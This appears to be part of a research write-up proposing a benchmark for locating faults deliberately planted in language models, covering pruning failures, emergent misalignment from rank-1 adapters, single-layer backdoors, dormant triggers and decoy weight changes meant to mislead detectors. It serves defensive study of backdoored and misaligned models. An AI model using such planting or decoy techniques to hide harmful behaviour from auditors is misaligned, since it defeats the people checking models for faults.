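Pruning can create failures that resemble broken behaviour more closely than a memorized sentence does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, studied questions for which a model ranked the correct option first but wrote a wrong answer when asked directly. They produced such failures by removing small weights from two models, then silenced one MLP block at a time to see which questions the model then answered correctly.

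In the pruned Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the block in layer 20 repaired 96.6% of the failures, and the effect peaked sharply at that layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was spread over layers 12 and 16. A ranking of Qwen's layers must put one of these two first, even though intervening at either one helps.

These layers are not known fault locations, because Li and colleagues do not report confining the pruning to one block. Pruning may have damaged weights throughout the network, and layer 20 may only transmit the effects of that damage to the answer. To use pruning as a planted fault, researchers would have to prune only one block.

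Li and colleagues also examined six cases in models with 0.5 to 31 billion parameters, including one pruned model. Silencing one MLP block repaired between 67.6% and 92.0% of the failures, and silencing the attention heads in the same layer always repaired fewer. Silencing the block caused errors on at most 12% of the questions the models had answered correctly.

The location was less clear at the level of neurons. In four cases, 32 neurons accounted for at least 87.5% of the block's repair effect, but in the other two they accounted for only 5.6% and 34.3%. A method might therefore identify the right layer even when no small group of neurons accounts for most of the repair effect.

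### Misalignment trained into one layer

Emergent misalignment can also serve as a planted fault. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced it with a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to a model whose original weights stay frozen. If $W$ is a table of weights, the adapter changes it to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, b a^\top$$

where training sets the vectors $a$ and $b$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For an input $x$, the adapter adds $\alpha(a \cdot x)\,b$ to the output. It measures how strongly the input points in one direction and writes a corresponding amount of another.

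Such an adapter suits a localization test well when it is confined to one layer, because every weight change is in that layer and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The behaviour it causes is also much closer to the failures developers worry about than a memorized sentence is. A 2025 online post, *emergent misalignment on a budget*, describes a similar result in a 32-billion-parameter model, where training an adapter on a single layer was enough to cause misalignment.

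The same post shows why the altered layer may be only part of the explanation. Extracting a direction from each adapter and adding it to the original model at one layer only partly reproduced the misalignment. One possible reason is that an adapter adds different amounts on different inputs, while a fixed vector is always the same.

Later components must turn an adapter's signal into an answer. Suppose an adapter in layer 20 writes a signal that an MLP block in layer 30 converts into harmful advice. Restoring the later block's normal output could stop the behaviour even though none of the block's weights have changed. The heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in three misaligned models might convert a signal in the same way.

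The behaviour itself needs careful measurement. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated between harmful and safe financial advice while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a single rank-1 adapter in some runs. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of harmful training didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round did bring the misalignment back.

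For a localization test, the harmful and harmless training answers should have similar lengths. Otherwise, a method might find components that control the length or style of an answer and be scored as if it had found the misalignment.

### Labelling the route as well as the source

Planting a fault in a known component makes it possible to check whether a method identifies the right one, but a method can be right by chance. For example, a method that always picks a middle layer will sometimes be correct.

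Researchers who study failures in software services have begun to address this problem. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 500 failures, each labelled with the path from the fault to the visible symptom. They knew which fault they had injected, so they started there and checked step by step which effects followed, instead of reasoning backwards from the symptom. They then asked 11 leading language models to diagnose the failures from monitoring data.

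The models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. They identified the exact set of root causes in 20.7%. Counting any correct service as a success would have greatly overstated their performance.

*DataTrace* (2026) applies a similar idea to data pipelines, where it derives the correct chain mechanically from records of which data came from which. A transformer's computation is just as well documented, so researchers could label the path of a planted fault in three steps:

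1. Run the model with and without the planted change on the same text.
2. Record which later components produce different outputs.
3. Use path patching to let the changed signal through one route at a time, and keep the routes that noticeably change the answer.

The third step favours patching methods because its label comes from patching. Only the planted location is independent of every method being compared, so each method's score for the path should be kept separate from its score for the source.

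The first version of OpenRCA provided neither the time of the injected fault nor a verified normal period, so most methods could not run on it, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). A test on neural networks should therefore supply the original model and matched harmless prompts, at least in its main part. A harder version could leave out the original model, to match cases where someone downloads a finished model from an unknown source.

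### Building the faults

A comparison of localization methods could use three open models from different families. Researchers would make 100 copies of each model, each with a planted fault that visibly changes its behaviour, and place ten faults at each of ten depths. A method that always favoured early or late layers would then score poorly overall. The faults could include rank-1 adapters trained on harmful advice, backdoors trained into a single head or MLP block, and blocks pruned so that the model stops refusing. An adapter near the end of the network may be too late to cause broad misalignment, so the researchers would first need to find out which faults work at each depth.

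They would prepare each copy as follows:

1. Fine-tune all the weights on harmless text, so that subtracting the original weights does not reveal the fault.
2. Freeze the model and plant the fault in one component.
3. Change another component by a similar amount through harmless training, as a decoy.
4. Check that the harmful behaviour appears and that removing the planted change stops it.

They would also make 20 copies whose faults have no visible effect on the test prompts. The DEFault++ benchmark excluded such cases, but real backdoors are usually dormant. Half of these copies could contain a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the prompts, and the other half a change too weak to affect any answer. Naming the changed component would count as a success in the backdoored copies and as a false alarm in the others.

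Another 40 copies would receive the harmless fine-tuning and no fault. The original model, which is completely unaltered, would provide one more check.

Researchers should also count how often the planted component is the one that changes most, and report the remaining cases separately, to avoid the weakness that Fang and colleagues found in easy service benchmarks.

### Running the comparison

Every method would receive the same prompts, the original model as its reference, and the same measure of behaviour, such as the log probability of a harmful answer minus that of a harmless one. The comparison would include these rankings:

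- **Anomaly only:** the change in each component's output, divided by its usual spread on ordinary text.
- **Random walk with restart:** the same anomaly scores, combined with a graph of which components read from which.
- **Attribution patching:** the estimated effect of restoring each component's output from the original model.
- **Weight Patching:** the fast version, copying from the altered model into the original one.
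- **Baselines:** random choice and the size of each component's weight change.

The first two rankings share their anomaly scores, so any difference between them comes from the graph. Khan and Farea's tests on services lacked this comparison. The researchers should choose the restart rate and other settings on a separate set of faults, which Pham didn't do for CIE.

Each ranking would get two scores, one for locating the component whose weights changed and one for locating a carrier. A carrier is a component for which restoring the normal output removes at least half of the harmful behaviour. To find the carriers, the researchers would use exact patching on every component, then on pairs of the strongest ones to reveal backups. Exact patching would be right about single carriers by definition, so the carrier score can test only the methods that need less compute.

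Suppose the attacker in the "copper lantern" example changed only the middle head. Both this head and the late block would be carriers, because restoring either one's output from the original model stops the harmful answer. A method that named the late block would earn the mark for finding a carrier but not the mark for finding the changed component.

For both marks, the researchers would report top-1 accuracy and the average rank of the correct component. If several components carry a fault, ranking any of them first could count as correct, but the researchers should also report how many of them are in the top five.

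With 100 faults, the measured accuracy of a method that is right half the time has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The test could therefore distinguish 70% accuracy from 50%, but not reliably 55% from 50%.

A ranking always puts some component first, so counting false alarms requires a cut-off. The researchers could set each method's cut-off so that it raises an alarm in one of 20 harmless copies, then count the alarms in the other 20. Weight Patching usually divides the effects it measures by the difference in behaviour between the two models. That difference is close to zero when neither model gives harmful answers, so this part of the test should use the undivided effects.

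The compute counted for each method should include all model runs, not only the final ranking. For each prompt, an anomaly score needs one run of the original model and one of the altered model. Attribution patching needs the same two runs and one backward pass, which typically takes about as much compute as two runs. A random walk could therefore use roughly half as much compute per prompt as attribution patching. The saving would be far larger compared with exact patching.

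### What would favour each method

The results should appear separately for each model. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu (2026) chose a root-cause method for each of 11 systems based on how the methods performed on the other ten. This picked the worse method for up to five systems and in one case lowered accuracy by 24.8 percentage points.

The table lists results that would support using each method.

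| Method | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Random walk | It clearly beats the anomaly-only ranking at most depths and in all three models, and comes close to attribution patching or finds faults that it misses |
| Anomaly only | It nearly matches the patching methods, even when the planted component does not change most |
| Attribution patching | It finds the most carriers, with few false alarms and close agreement with exact patching |
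| Weight Patching | It finds the most changed components and is not misled by the decoys |

Attribution patching and Weight Patching could both succeed, since attribution patching is better suited to finding carriers and Weight Patching to finding altered weights. If the random walk improved on the anomaly scores only for faults in early layers, that would probably be because it tends to drift towards the input. If searching by the size of the weight change found the fault as often as Weight Patching did, the decoys would have been too weak to make the test informative.
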